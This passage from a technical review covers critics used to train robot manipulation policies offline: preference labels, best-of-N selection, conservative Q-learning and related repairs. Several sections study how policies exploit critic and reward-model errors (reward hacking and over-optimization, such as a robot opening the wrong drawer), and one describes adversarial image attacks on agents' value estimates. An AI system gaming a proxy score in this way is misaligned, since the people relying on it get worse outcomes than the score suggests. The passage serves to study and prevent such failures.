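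A new critic often made results worse because it had to evaluate a policy that the recordings do not show. The further the policy moves from the recorded behavior, the fewer recorded steps resemble what it would do. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that each round also selects actions that the previous critic overrated, and that the next critic inherits these errors because it is trained on the same data and often starts from the previous critic's weights. They recommend repeated improvement for large datasets that cover many actions, and a single step when the behavior policy is already fairly good but its data are narrow. Most robot demonstrations are closer to the narrow case.

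A compromise is to split one large policy change into several small ones. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained chains of policies on nine simulated locomotion tasks, keeping each policy close to the one before it. Only the first policy in a chain affected the critic's training targets. For moderately large total changes, the average score was 79.9 with four steps and 41.9 with one. For the largest changes, the averages fell to 41.4 and 19.3, so splitting the change delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

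Most of the benefit came from the first policy in the chain, which was allowed only a quarter of the total move. For moderately large moves, it already scored about 71, and the later steps added nine points. When Choi and colleagues kept each later policy close to the first one instead of the one just before it, the average changed by less than a point. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for staying near the data than for taking repeated steps.

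### Training a critic before the policy improves

Robotics groups often pretrain a policy on demonstrations and then improve it through practice. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretraining the critic helps too. It compares a pretrained critic with a randomly initialized one on six simulated robot manipulation tasks, using the same pretrained policy for both critics in each task. The tasks are lifting a block, placing a can, fitting a tool onto a square peg, stacking or arranging cubes, operating objects such as drawers and windows, and solving a puzzle with buttons.

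The pretrained critic made little difference and slowed learning on several tasks. Where it gave an early advantage, the other critic soon caught up.

To find out why, Dong and colleagues measured "preference accuracy". In each state, they took one action from the pretrained policy and a reference action from an agent trained with reinforcement learning to nearly 100 percent success. Preference accuracy is the share of these pairs in which a critic scores the reference action higher. They averaged over ten reference critics to reduce the influence of any single training run. The measure is close to what labeling requires of a critic, since it depends only on which of two actions in the same state scores higher.

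Even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time and its critic had finished training, that critic ranked actions slightly differently from the critics produced by online training. The preferences were close, so much of what the pretrained critic had learned remained relevant. Because the starting policy was so good, some of the disagreements may involve two actions that work equally well, in which case lower preference accuracy would not mean worse labels.

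Dong and colleagues tried three ways of improving the policy against the critic during pretraining, so that the critic would learn to evaluate a better policy. One learned small corrections to the policy's actions, another trained a separate policy to maximize the critic's score while imitating the original, and the third adjusted actions along the critic's gradient. None improved preference accuracy or later performance. The critic could not learn from the offline data how the corrected actions would turn out.

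The recordings were also too uniform. Actions sampled from a single policy cluster tightly, so the critic is trained on few alternatives in each state and learns roughly the state's value regardless of the action. Such a critic can predict returns well and still be useless for choosing between two actions. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let each attempt the task, and pooled the attempts as starting data for online training. On average, performance was 1.26 times as high as with ordinary critic pretraining. It generally rose with the number of policies even when the total number of attempts stayed the same, so variety helped, not just quantity. But the method needs new attempts, which take time on a real robot.

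### Re-evaluating the policy each round

RECAP also collects new attempts each round, but its critic learns from returns from a mix of old policies, human corrections and demonstrations. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a critic's values don't correspond to any single policy that could be run. The critic may undervalue a recovery movement that the latest policy performs well but older policies did not.

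ALOE instead bootstraps with 50-command chunks of actions drawn from the current policy, so its critic evaluates that policy. Because this also exposes the critic to unfamiliar actions, ALOE trains a small group of critics and is deliberately pessimistic, using the lowest score when updating the policy. The policy learns only from recorded chunks through weighted regression, which keeps its actions closer to the data. Both the critic and the policy train again after each round of attempts and human corrections.

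On four real-robot tasks, with 60 attempts per method on each, ALOE had the highest success rates. The main comparison is with weighted regression based on a critic of the mixed data:

| Task | Mixed-data critic | ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 65% | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 52% | 59% |
| Sorting products | 80% | 87% |
| Placing phone accessories | 80% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues tested RECAP only on the accessory task, where it reached 70 percent. They labeled only the top 10 percent of the robot's own actions as positive, the strict setting that Amin and colleagues used for T-shirts and shorts.

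The two critics in the table differ in whose future they predict and in what they score. ALOE's critic scores actions, while the other scores only states. On laundry, hiding the actions from ALOE's critic lowered the success rate from 58.7 to 50.3 percent, and replacing bootstrapping with observed returns lowered it further to 45.0 percent. With only 60 attempts each, neither drop is conclusive on its own.

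On attempts by the current policy, ALOE's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual returns, compared with 0.76 for the other critic. The rank correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Preference labels use only the order of the scores, so ALOE's advantage nearly disappears by this measure. Neither kind of correlation directly tests how well a critic labels preferences, because a label compares two actions at the same moment, while the correlations compare different moments in the attempts.

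### States without labels

A preference loss trains the policy at recorded states. At deployment, a slightly different squeeze may leave the ball off-center in the gripper, in a position that no operator produced. The policy's next action then depends on how its network generalizes from labels at the recorded states, even if all those labels were correct.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that this kind of generalization often limits performance more than the critic does. They trained 15,488 policies across eight simulated environments, separately varying how much data the critic and the policy received. They also combined different ways of training the critic with three ways of using it: weighted regression, drawing actions from a clone and taking the one with the highest score, and following the critic's gradient while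 staying near the data.

How the policy used the critic often mattered more than how the critic was trained. On a walking robot with varied, exploratory data, policies using the same critic scored 99 with weighted regression, 140 by choosing the action the critic scored highest, and 191 by using the critic's gradient. The exception was a large maze with sparse rewards, long routes and poor demonstrations. There, policies scored between 12 and 24 with one type of critic and zero with the other, however they used it. Real robot tasks often have similarly sparse rewards and long sequences of actions.

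To examine generalization, Park and colleagues measured how far an offline policy's actions were from an expert's on the training states, on held-out recorded states and on the states the policy itself reached. They then trained the policy further through interaction on six tasks. In many of the tasks, the error fell only on the states the policy reached, so the offline policy seemed to have little left to learn on states like the recorded ones. The error on reached states was also the best predictor of performance.

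Some of the effort that goes into improving critics may be better spent recording more varied states. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the policies trained on that data generally improved, even though the recorded behavior was worse. For a robot arm learning to pick up a ball, recordings of an operator recovering an off-center ball may be more useful than another hundred clean pick-ups.

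However, the results are less reassuring about critic labels than the paper's title suggests. Park and colleagues chose critics that train without using the new policy, which avoids the feedback that made DDPG's values diverge. They did not test preference losses. Their closest equivalent was to take the action that the critic scored highest among those proposed by a behavior-cloned policy. With either of two critics, this method beat weighted regression on the exploratory data but lost to it on a kitchen task and on the hopping robot. With implicit Q-learning as the critic, it scored 75 against 80 on the kitchen task and 43 against 53 on the hopping robot. This pattern would make sense if a critic must be trained on varied actions before it can choose well among new ones.

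Nudging each action in the direction that raised the critic's score also improved many policies at deployment, as did training the policy further against the critic on the states it reached. Both techniques rely on the critic in states where the policy generalizes poorly, so the critic's guidance must have been useful there, at least in these simulations.

Park and colleagues tuned how strongly each policy followed its critic, separately for each task and amount of data. If a critic was poor, they could choose a setting that kept the policy close to the recordings, so the critic's errors did less damage. A group that cannot test its robot before deployment cannot tune this setting the same way.

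## How a policy exploits its critic's errors

A policy exploits its critic when a change in the policy raises the critic's score but lowers the true return. Suppose training makes a robot arm squeeze harder because the critic overrates hard squeezes. If the critic's predicted chance of success rises from 60 to 80 percent while the real chance drops from 60 to 50, the policy has exploited the critic. If the real chance instead rises to 65 percent, the critic was too optimistic but the policy still improved. Overrating a squeeze that the policy never chooses doesn't lower the true return.

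### Reversed rankings

Write J(π) for a policy's true expected return and Ĵ(π) for the return the critic predicts. A move from π to π′ is exploitation when

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of this kind for world models, which are learned simulators that predict the next state. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper adapts an earlier definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The rewritten case keeps the real world but uses an invented reward that is higher for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one, so the worse policy ranks higher, as it did in the faulty model. The converse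 is false, because if the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward can change the ranking but a wrong prediction of the next state can't.

Training uses a critic's score as it would use a reward, so evidence about policies exploiting reward models is also relevant to critics, even though a critic is neither a simulator nor a reward function.

The paper also proves that exploitation is almost always possible. If policies can vary continuously in every direction, any world model that gets the ranking wrong must reverse at least one pair of policies, even among policies close to the best, unless it rates every policy the same. Long tasks require a very accurate model. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. To guarantee that no reversal exceeds 1 point in both rankings, the model's transition probabilities must be accurate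 to within about 0.01 percent. This is a worst-case bound, and most models will do better.

The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, but its idea also applies to critics. Suppose the policy has two settings, how firmly it squeezes and how fast it carries. A little more firmness adds 1 point to both the critic's score and the true return. A little more speed adds 1 point to the critic's score but takes 0.5 points off the true return, so carrying faster is exploitation. A gradient step on the critic's score raises both settings equally, so the true return still goes up by 0.5. If the extra speed took 2 points off the true return instead, the same step would lower the true return by 1.

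An exploitable error in the critic does not always do damage. Whether it does depends on how well the critic's slope aligns with the true slope. The policy doesn't have to intend to deceive or know that a critic exists. Gradient steps that follow the critic's slope can exploit the error, and so can selection that keeps the highest-scoring outputs.

### A collapse from choosing among four candidates

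*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example in robotics. The paper tests MolmoAct2, a VLA with 5.5 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in original and altered scenes. On its own, the policy succeeded in 75.0 percent of trials. When it sampled four action chunks at each decision and the robot executed the one the critic scored highest, success fell to 4.3 percent.

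The critic had several of the usual safeguards. It consisted of ten networks, and its score was the average of their estimates minus half the standard deviation, so disagreement lowered the score. Kim and colleagues trained a separate critic for each task, using the policy's own attempts. The bootstrapping target used the action the policy had taken next, which avoids the unfamiliar actions that made DDPG's values diverge. On the standard LIBERO tasks, critics of this design gave successful attempts higher values than failed ones, and the values rose as a successful attempt progressed.

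More candidates made the results worse on all four groups of tasks. The last column gives the critic's score for the chosen candidate minus its average score for all candidates.

| Task group | Policy alone | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Critic's apparent gain, 4 to 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
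| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

Kim and colleagues call a rising apparent gain with falling success a characteristic sign of over-optimization. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the highest of sixteen scores normally exceeds the average by more than the highest of four does, even with a perfect critic. The size of the gain is better evidence. The robot executes ten commands and then chooses again, so a trial contains many choices, and the true gains from those choices add up to the total improvement. If a success is worth 1, five true gains of 0.224 would already exceed the difference between certain failure and certain success, so most of the apparent gain must have been error.

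Their explanation is that the critic is reliable only where its training data are dense, and that choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors unusual ones that the critic overrates. They also ruled out some simpler causes by confirming that the ranking was not reversed and that the candidates were independent samples.

Random error alone could not have caused the collapse. If the scores had been unrelated to quality, picking the highest-scoring of four actions would have been equivalent to sampling one action from the policy, and success would have stayed near 75 percent. An exact critic could not have lowered success either, so the critic's errors must have favored actions that were worse than the policy's average.

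Rare, disastrous actions are not enough to explain the drop in success. In the original scenes, the policy alone succeeded 97.2 percent of the time. Suppose every failure came from one disastrous action, and the critic picked a disastrous candidate whenever there was one among the four. The risk at each choice would then be about four times as high, and success would fall to 0.972⁴, or 89 percent, but it actually fell to 8.2 percent.

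More likely, the critic favored actions that the policy takes fairly often and normally recovers from. An arm that reaches slightly too high one moment and slightly too low the next can stay on course. If the critic picks the highest reach every time, the small errors add up and the arm misses the ball. The arm also ends up in positions that the policy's own attempts rarely reached, where the critic has even less evidence.

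### Where the same kind of critic did no harm

Kim and colleagues also used the MolmoAct2 critics to adjust actions while the policy was generating them, by following the gradient of the critic's score. Three versions of this method raised average success from 75.0 percent to between 76.0 and 76.2 percent.

Such a correction starts from an ordinary sample and moves it. If the critic's error changes gradually from one action to the next, a short move changes the error only slightly. Best-of-four selection compares actions from across the policy's whole range, where the errors can differ much more. Being able to adjust the strength of the corrections also helped. Kim and colleagues chose the strength for each group of tasks by success rate, and one version used the weakest setting on two of the four groups. Best-of-N had no comparably gentle setting because they never tried fewer than four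 candidates.

Following the critic's gradient is not always safe. In the tool-hanging experiment of Tang and colleagues, one tiny gradient step on the policy's weights halved the success rate. When Kim and colleagues used critic gradients to fine-tune MolmoAct2 itself, its average success rate dropped to 56 percent. They attributed this to the difficulty of fine-tuning such a large model in the time allowed, so the critic may not have caused the drop.

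With other policies, best-of-N selection made little difference. On the standard LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA, a much smaller model, the success rate changed from 76.6 to 78.0 percent on one group of tasks, from 89.6 to 90.6 on another, from 71.6 to 71.2 on a third, and not at all on the fourth. On kitchen tasks with the π0.5 model, it rose from 44.0 to 45.6 percent. These figures are slightly inflated, because Kim and colleagues reported the best of three candidate numbers for each group. In *OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), choosing the best of eight candidates added two to four percentage points on three simulated benchmarks.

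Some of the difference could come from how the critic was trained, since the OVOGO critic had extra training in ranking actions within the same state. Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, isolated this factor by comparing two critics with the same architecture, data and selection rule. With π0.5 on 18 kitchen tasks, one critic raised the success rate from 49.7 to 59.2 percent, while the other, trained by ordinary bootstrapping, raised it only to 50.8 percent. The training method can therefore determine whether selection helps, although neither critic caused a collapse.

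Another possible cause is that Kim and colleagues' critic predicted returns as if the unassisted policy would act after the chosen chunk, when in fact the critic was used to select later chunks too. This mismatch cannot by itself explain a collapse, because exact scores for the unassisted policy would still have led to improvement. *VGAS* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training its critic to predict returns when it continues to be used for selection.

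The data may matter more. A policy that succeeds 97 percent of the time produces few failures for a critic to learn from, and Dong and colleagues found that recordings from a single policy vary too little to train a critic to compare actions. But SmolVLA's critics worked on a group of tasks where that policy succeeded 90 percent of the time, so a high success rate is not a sufficient explanation either. No experiment has yet swapped the data, the policy and the critic one at a time.

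### How true performance rises and then falls

Exploitation can also begin while the policy is still improving. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores that Robometer assigned to its attempts from camera images. Robometer scores what has already happened, so it is a reward model, not a critic. Training raised the success rate from 17.2 to 27.4 percent, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task, from 14.1 to 25.0 percent. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

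On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 17.5 percent of 120 trials, compared with 10.8 percent for the starting policy. But they also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent, an increase that the success rate alone would not reveal.

The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each behavior's probability by exp(score/η), explains the pattern. When η is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most failures made little progress and scored low, so they became less common, while successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common.

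Luo and colleagues tested this reasoning on a stacking task with three arrangements of the blocks. They predicted beforehand that training would increase wrong-object stacks in one arrangement but not in the other two. The share of wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the others.

If the wrong behavior has the highest score of all, stronger optimization eventually makes success fall. Luo and colleagues had a second starting policy for the drawer task, with 23.0 percent successes and 16.6 percent wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored these outcomes 0.63 and 0.70, and the average over all attempts was 0.34. Applying the formula to these figures, and treating all attempts with the same outcome as equal in score, gives the following:

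| η | Average score | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 45% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 40% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 4% | 96% |

The score rises all the way down the table, but success peaks at about 45 percent and then collapses. This decline is over-optimization. In actual training from this policy, Luo and colleagues saw only the early part of the pattern, where success rose 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures rose 3.8. They saw the decline in a simpler setup, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs for a frozen policy. With one of the two training algorithms, the choices in both runs concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs and success fell.

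Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same rise and fall for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimized against smaller models trained on its labels. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then declined. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with DPO and related losses, often within the first pass through the dataset. DPO trains without a separate reward model, and its loss keeps falling during the decline.

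When the same action wins every comparison, DPO's penalty doesn't stop the policy at any finite point, so critic labels can push it past the peak even if η seems cautious. In SWEET-RL, such a push led to a collapse in which a language agent's replies became shorter and shorter.

A policy can exploit a critic even when the critic's average accuracy is good. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure. The test contained many easy failures, so the average hid Robometer's weakness on the one kind that training would make more common.

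### When the loss is at fault

A policy can also get worse when every label comes from the true rewards. In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO lowers the probability of the best answer because the policy has only one adjustable number. This is not exploitation, since no critic error is involved, but someone who looks only at the outcome could easily blame a bad critic.

Gopalan and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. Every policy implies a set of rewards, equal to η times the log-ratio between its probabilities and the reference policy's. A policy with few parameters can express only some sets of rewards. DPO finds the expressible set that best reproduces the comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the true rewards are not expressible, the errors in the rewards DPO finds depend on the mix of pairs.

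In the example, comparisons between the first and third answers raise the adjustable number, θ, which makes the best answer less likely, while the other two kinds of comparison lower it. With equal numbers of each kind, θ falls and the best answer becomes more likely. θ rises instead when there are more than about 3.6 times as many comparisons between the first and third answers as there are of each other kind.

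This matters for critic labels because the labeling method determines which pairs exist. PAO-DP compares the recorded action with the highest-scored candidate and never compares the other candidates with each other, so its mix of pairs is very uneven. Robot policies have many more parameters than the example, and nobody has measured how much this problem affects them.

A reward-based method would avoid the failure in the example, since small enough steps on the true average reward cannot lower it. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on part of a multiple-choice benchmark, AuxDPO reached 52.0 percent accuracy on the rest, compared with 46.6 percent for DPO.

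### Labeling again with the same errors

Suppose a group trains a policy on critic labels, makes the result the new reference policy, and labels again with the same critic. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/η) again, so after k rounds the total factor is exp(k · score/η). In the idealized case, ten rounds with η = 0.5 are equivalent to one aggressive round with η = 0.05, so the final policy is far from the original even though each round stays close to the one before it. In the drawer table, one round with η = 0.5 raises success from 23 to 36 percent, but ten rounds leave it at 25 percent, with the wrong drawer open three times in four.

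Sampling new candidates from the updated policy makes the problem worse. If the critic overrates hard squeezes, the first round of training makes them more common. The next candidates then include even harder squeezes, which the original policy would rarely have produced, and the critic's training data doesn't show that these fail.

Retraining the critic on the same recordings may not fix this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that several rounds did worse than one. New attempts can correct the critic, but they correct random error more reliably than bias. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a paper on training critics for language agents, proves that if a critic's bias can be as large as B for each action, it can reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by up to 2B, even with more rollouts.

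Fresh data seems to prevent the worst of this exploitation in practice. Yang and colleagues ran three rounds on simulated two-armed tasks, adding 100 new attempts per task between rounds, and the success rate rose each time. RECAP's policies for T-shirts and boxes also improved over two rounds. But three rounds is a short test, and in both methods the success and failure labels on new attempts did not depend on the critic.

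### Deliberate attacks on value estimates

Someone who wants a robot to fail can search for a critic's errors directly. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a world model from images and train a policy and a critic inside it. The researchers had full access to each network and calculated small changes to the camera image, with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one attack, they chose the changes that most reduced the critic's value estimate. In others, they made the policy's actions more random or disrupted the agent's internal state.

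Across 20 simulated tasks, the attack on the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, more than any of the other four. Making the policy's actions more random came next, with 28. Random noise of the same size did much less harm. Zhang and colleagues varied the timing of the attacks on four tasks. On these, altering every second frame still did considerable harm, but when only every sixth frame was altered, the agents performed almost as well as under random noise. On a reaching task, images altered to fool one agent also impaired the other three.

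Zhang and colleagues attacked agents only after training. A Dreamer policy does not use its critic when choosing actions, so lowering the critic's value estimate cannot directly change the action. The attack probably did damage because the policy and the critic both take the same internal summary of the image as input, so a change that causes errors in one also causes errors in the other.

An attacker who altered training images could also corrupt the labels, but the effect would depend on how the method produces them. To reverse a preference pair, the attacker would have to change the difference between the two actions' scores, because an error that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect which action is preferred. RECAP's labels are easier to corrupt because RECAP compares the values of two moments, so lowering the value of the later image alone could give one second of good motion a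 negative label.

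## Training critics whose rankings hold up

Recordings don't determine a critic's score for an action that no operator took. Repairs to the critic add something that does, such as a penalty, a restriction on which actions the critic uses, a vote among several critics, or an assumed order of actions. Most of these repairs aim to stop value estimates from growing without limit, but a critic whose estimates stay bounded can still rank two actions in the wrong order.

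### Penalizing the policy's actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual bootstrapping loss:

loss = α · ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ) + ½ · ( bootstrapping error )²

The penalty lowers the scores of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded ones, with a strength set by α. If the critic could fit every action separately, each score would settle at

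Q(s,a) = target − α · ( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1 )

where the target is the usual bootstrapping target. An action's score falls if the policy takes it more often than the operators did, and rises if the policy takes it less often.

Suppose the operators squeezed firmly half the time and the policy does so 80 percent of the time. With α = 0.1, the firm squeeze's score falls from 0.72 to 0.66 and the light one's rises from 0.36 to 0.42. The policy's average value under these scores is 0.61, below its true value of 0.65. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required α shrinks as the dataset grows.

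The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, not each action. In the example, the critic now overrates the light squeeze, and the gap between the two squeezes' scores has shrunk from 0.36 to 0.24. With α = 0.3 they tie at 0.54, and with a larger α the critic for this policy ranks them in the wrong order. Kumar and colleagues also describe a stricter version that leaves out the average over recorded actions and gives a lower bound for every action. In this one-step calculation, it lowers every score by a further α, so it doesn't change the order of the two squeezes.

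The scores of new actions can fall much further. Suppose a squeeze from the side has a true value of 0.90 and makes up 1 percent of the recordings but 20 percent of the policy's choices. With α = 0.1, its score falls from 0.90 to −1.0, although no return in this task can be negative. The score of a careless squeeze that always failed, and that the policy no longer uses, rises from 0 to 0.1, so the critic ranks a recorded failure above a good new action. Choi and Xu raise this objection, which matters most when the recordings contain many failures.

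Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α always widens the average gap in favor of recorded actions. They see this as an advantage because it keeps the policy near the data. In a preference pair, it raises the recorded action's relative score regardless of the action's quality. That could offset the overestimation that comes from picking the best-scored of ten candidates, but nothing ensures that the increase matches the size of the critic's errors.

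Conservative Q-learning (CQL) worked well on mixed data. On three datasets that combined random and expert locomotion, it scored between 91 and 111, while the best competing scores were 53, 3 and 11. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance on two of these mixtures fell as the share of random data rose. This may be because CQL's penalty favors random recorded actions as much as expert ones, but the smaller share of expert data could also explain the decline.

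### A floor under the penalty

Very low scores also cause a problem when the robot starts to practice. Suppose the critic scores a good squeeze at −1.0 and the robot tries a clumsy one that earns 0.2. The clumsy squeeze now looks better, and training moves the policy towards it. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Cal-QL* on a simulated pick-and-place task, where CQL's success rate dropped when practice began and recovered only as its scores rose to the scale of real returns.

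Their remedy changes one term of the penalty. Where CQL averages Q(s,a) over the policy's actions, Cal-QL averages

max( Q(s,a), V_b(s) )

where V_b(s) is the value of the behavior policy, which they estimate from observed returns. The penalty stops lowering a score once it reaches this floor. In the ball example the floor is 0.54, the operators' average. The side squeeze would now outrank the light squeeze and the careless one, but it would still lose to the firm squeeze at 0.72, even though its true value is 0.90. The floor mainly corrects comparisons with recorded actions that were below average.

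A neural network also generalizes between nearby actions, which can undo part of this benefit. Choi and Xu trained critics with CQL and Cal-QL on a toy problem with one state and a two-dimensional action, where some recorded actions succeeded and others failed. With both methods, following the critic's gradient from many new actions led to recorded failures.

Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks. Choi and Xu could not reproduce the published scores for CQL or Cal-QL with the released code, and found large differences between training runs. In their experiments, a simpler baseline reached almost 100 percent on one maze where it had scored near zero in the original paper.

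### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids the question of how to score new actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value and a Q-function with two losses:

loss for V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

loss for Q = ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s,a) )²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action scores below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action that scores above V has a weight of 0.9, and one that scores below it has 0.1. This puts V above the average, at a statistic called an expectile. If half the recorded squeezes are firm and half are light, V is 0.54 for τ = 0.5, 0.61 for τ = 0.7 and 0.68 for τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.72, the value of the best recorded action.

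This lets the critic estimate what a better policy would achieve without scoring an action that nobody recorded. The separate V also keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the estimate. If a badly held ball once happened to roll onto the plate, an expectile over outcomes would score the action as if the robot could repeat that accident. The loss for Q instead averages over each action's outcomes, and V gives extra weight to high values only when comparing actions.

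The drawback is that τ has to be chosen. If only one recorded squeeze in ten is firm, V with τ = 0.9 is only 0.54, so the critic undervalues rare good actions. A higher τ reduces this problem but makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high cut the method's total return by 16.2 percent. With the original settings, the method scored a total of 378 on six mazes, compared with 304 for CQL, and the two were about equal on locomotion.

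A critic trained on recordings may also give unreliable preference labels, because recordings rarely show two different actions in the same state. The critic may then learn little more than the state's value, as Dong and colleagues found with recordings from a single policy. It would score ten new candidates almost the same, and their order would depend on small random variations in training. PAO-DP takes its labels from a critic of this kind.

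A critic's rankings of actions can improve only if the action influences its score. *Q-VGM* feeds the action into every hidden layer of its critic, because the compressed image and instruction contain many more numbers than the action. It also adds noise to the robot's attempts during data collection, which gives the critic more varied actions to learn from. On one group of LIBERO tasks, following this critic's gradient during training raised the success rate from 77.6 to 88.9 percent.

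That paper also varied the critic's training method while keeping the data and policy update the same. The policy reached 87.8 percent with CQL, 87.0 with a critic that bootstrapped from the next recorded action without an expectile, and 84.5 with Cal-QL. All four critics improved the starting policy, and the gain was larger than the differences between them. The test covers only offline training, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues designed Cal-QL for a robot that goes on to practice after offline training.

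### What several critics cannot detect

Clipped double Q-learning takes the lower of two scores. Larger ensembles take the lowest of many, or use

score = average of the critics − k · spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of their scores. For ten critics with bell-curve errors, the lowest score is on average about 1.54 spreads below the mean, so the two rules are similar.

Suppose ten critics give the side squeeze an average of 0.80 with a spread of 0.20, and the firm squeeze an average of 0.72 with a spread of 0.05. With k = 0.5, the side squeeze wins by 0.70 to 0.695. With k = 1, the firm squeeze wins by 0.67 to 0.60. The label depends on k, and the recordings don't show which value of k is right.

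Neither rule removes an error that the critics share. If all ten overrate the side squeeze, by 0.30 on average with a spread of 0.05, the lowest score is still about 0.22 too high.

Kumar and colleagues measured the error in critics' value estimates on three datasets from a hopping robot. Taking the lowest estimate from two critics gave values at least 3.7 million too high. Taking the lowest from twenty still gave values between 2,470 and 885,000 too high, whereas CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 too low. Those ensembles bootstrapped from the policy's own actions, which lets errors compound. But avoiding such targets is not sufficient protection. The critic behind the fall from 75 to 4 percent in best-of-four selection used targets based on recorded actions, as well as ten networks and a penalty on disagreement.

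Penalizing each score separately is also a poor match for preference labels, which depend on the difference between two scores. In a dim scene, ten critics may give very different chances of success and still all rank a firm squeeze above a light one. The uncertainty penalty for a label should therefore be based on how much the score difference varies across critics, calculated by subtracting the two scores within each critic before combining the results.

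### RankQ's invented comparisons

In RankQ, Choi and Xu train the critic directly on comparisons. For each action from a successful attempt, they create four alternatives. The first adds a little random noise to the action, the second adds twice as much, the third is entirely random, and the fourth comes from an unrelated state. The critic should score the original above all four, the slightly noisy version above the noisier one, and the noisier one above the random action. An action from a failed attempt only has to score above a random action.

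Each comparison adds a term to the bootstrapping loss:

log( 1 + e^( Q(worse) − Q(better) ) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the derivation of DPO, so the critic also learns from preference pairs. The labels come from a rule, not from measured outcomes of the altered actions.

The largest benefits came when failures dominated the data. Choi and Xu started with a VLA, trained offline on 200 of its own simulated attempts per task, and then let the robot make 800 more attempts. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

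| Task | Start | CQL, offline | RankQ, offline | Best method without RankQ, after practice | RankQ, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 73.5% | 74.3% | 89.7% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| Stacking cubes | 24.0% | 7.8% | 70.7% | 29.7% | 94.0% |
| Spoon in bowl | 20.5% | 16.7% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 80.0% |

On the last two tasks, about four in five attempts had failed, and offline CQL made the policy worse. A version of CQL that accounted for which attempts succeeded stayed close to the starting policy on cube stacking, so accounting for success does not explain RankQ's gain. Removing the comparisons with actions from unrelated states caused a substantial collapse, while removing those with random actions changed little. The critic must use both the scene and the action to tell a suitable action from one that belongs to a different moment. The baselines did not include implicit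 Q-learning.

Offline training with RankQ didn't help when the scenes were more varied and only about 8 percent of the 800 initial attempts had succeeded. The success rate was 4 percent before practice. After much more practice in simulation, it reached 88 percent, compared with 74 percent for Cal-QL.

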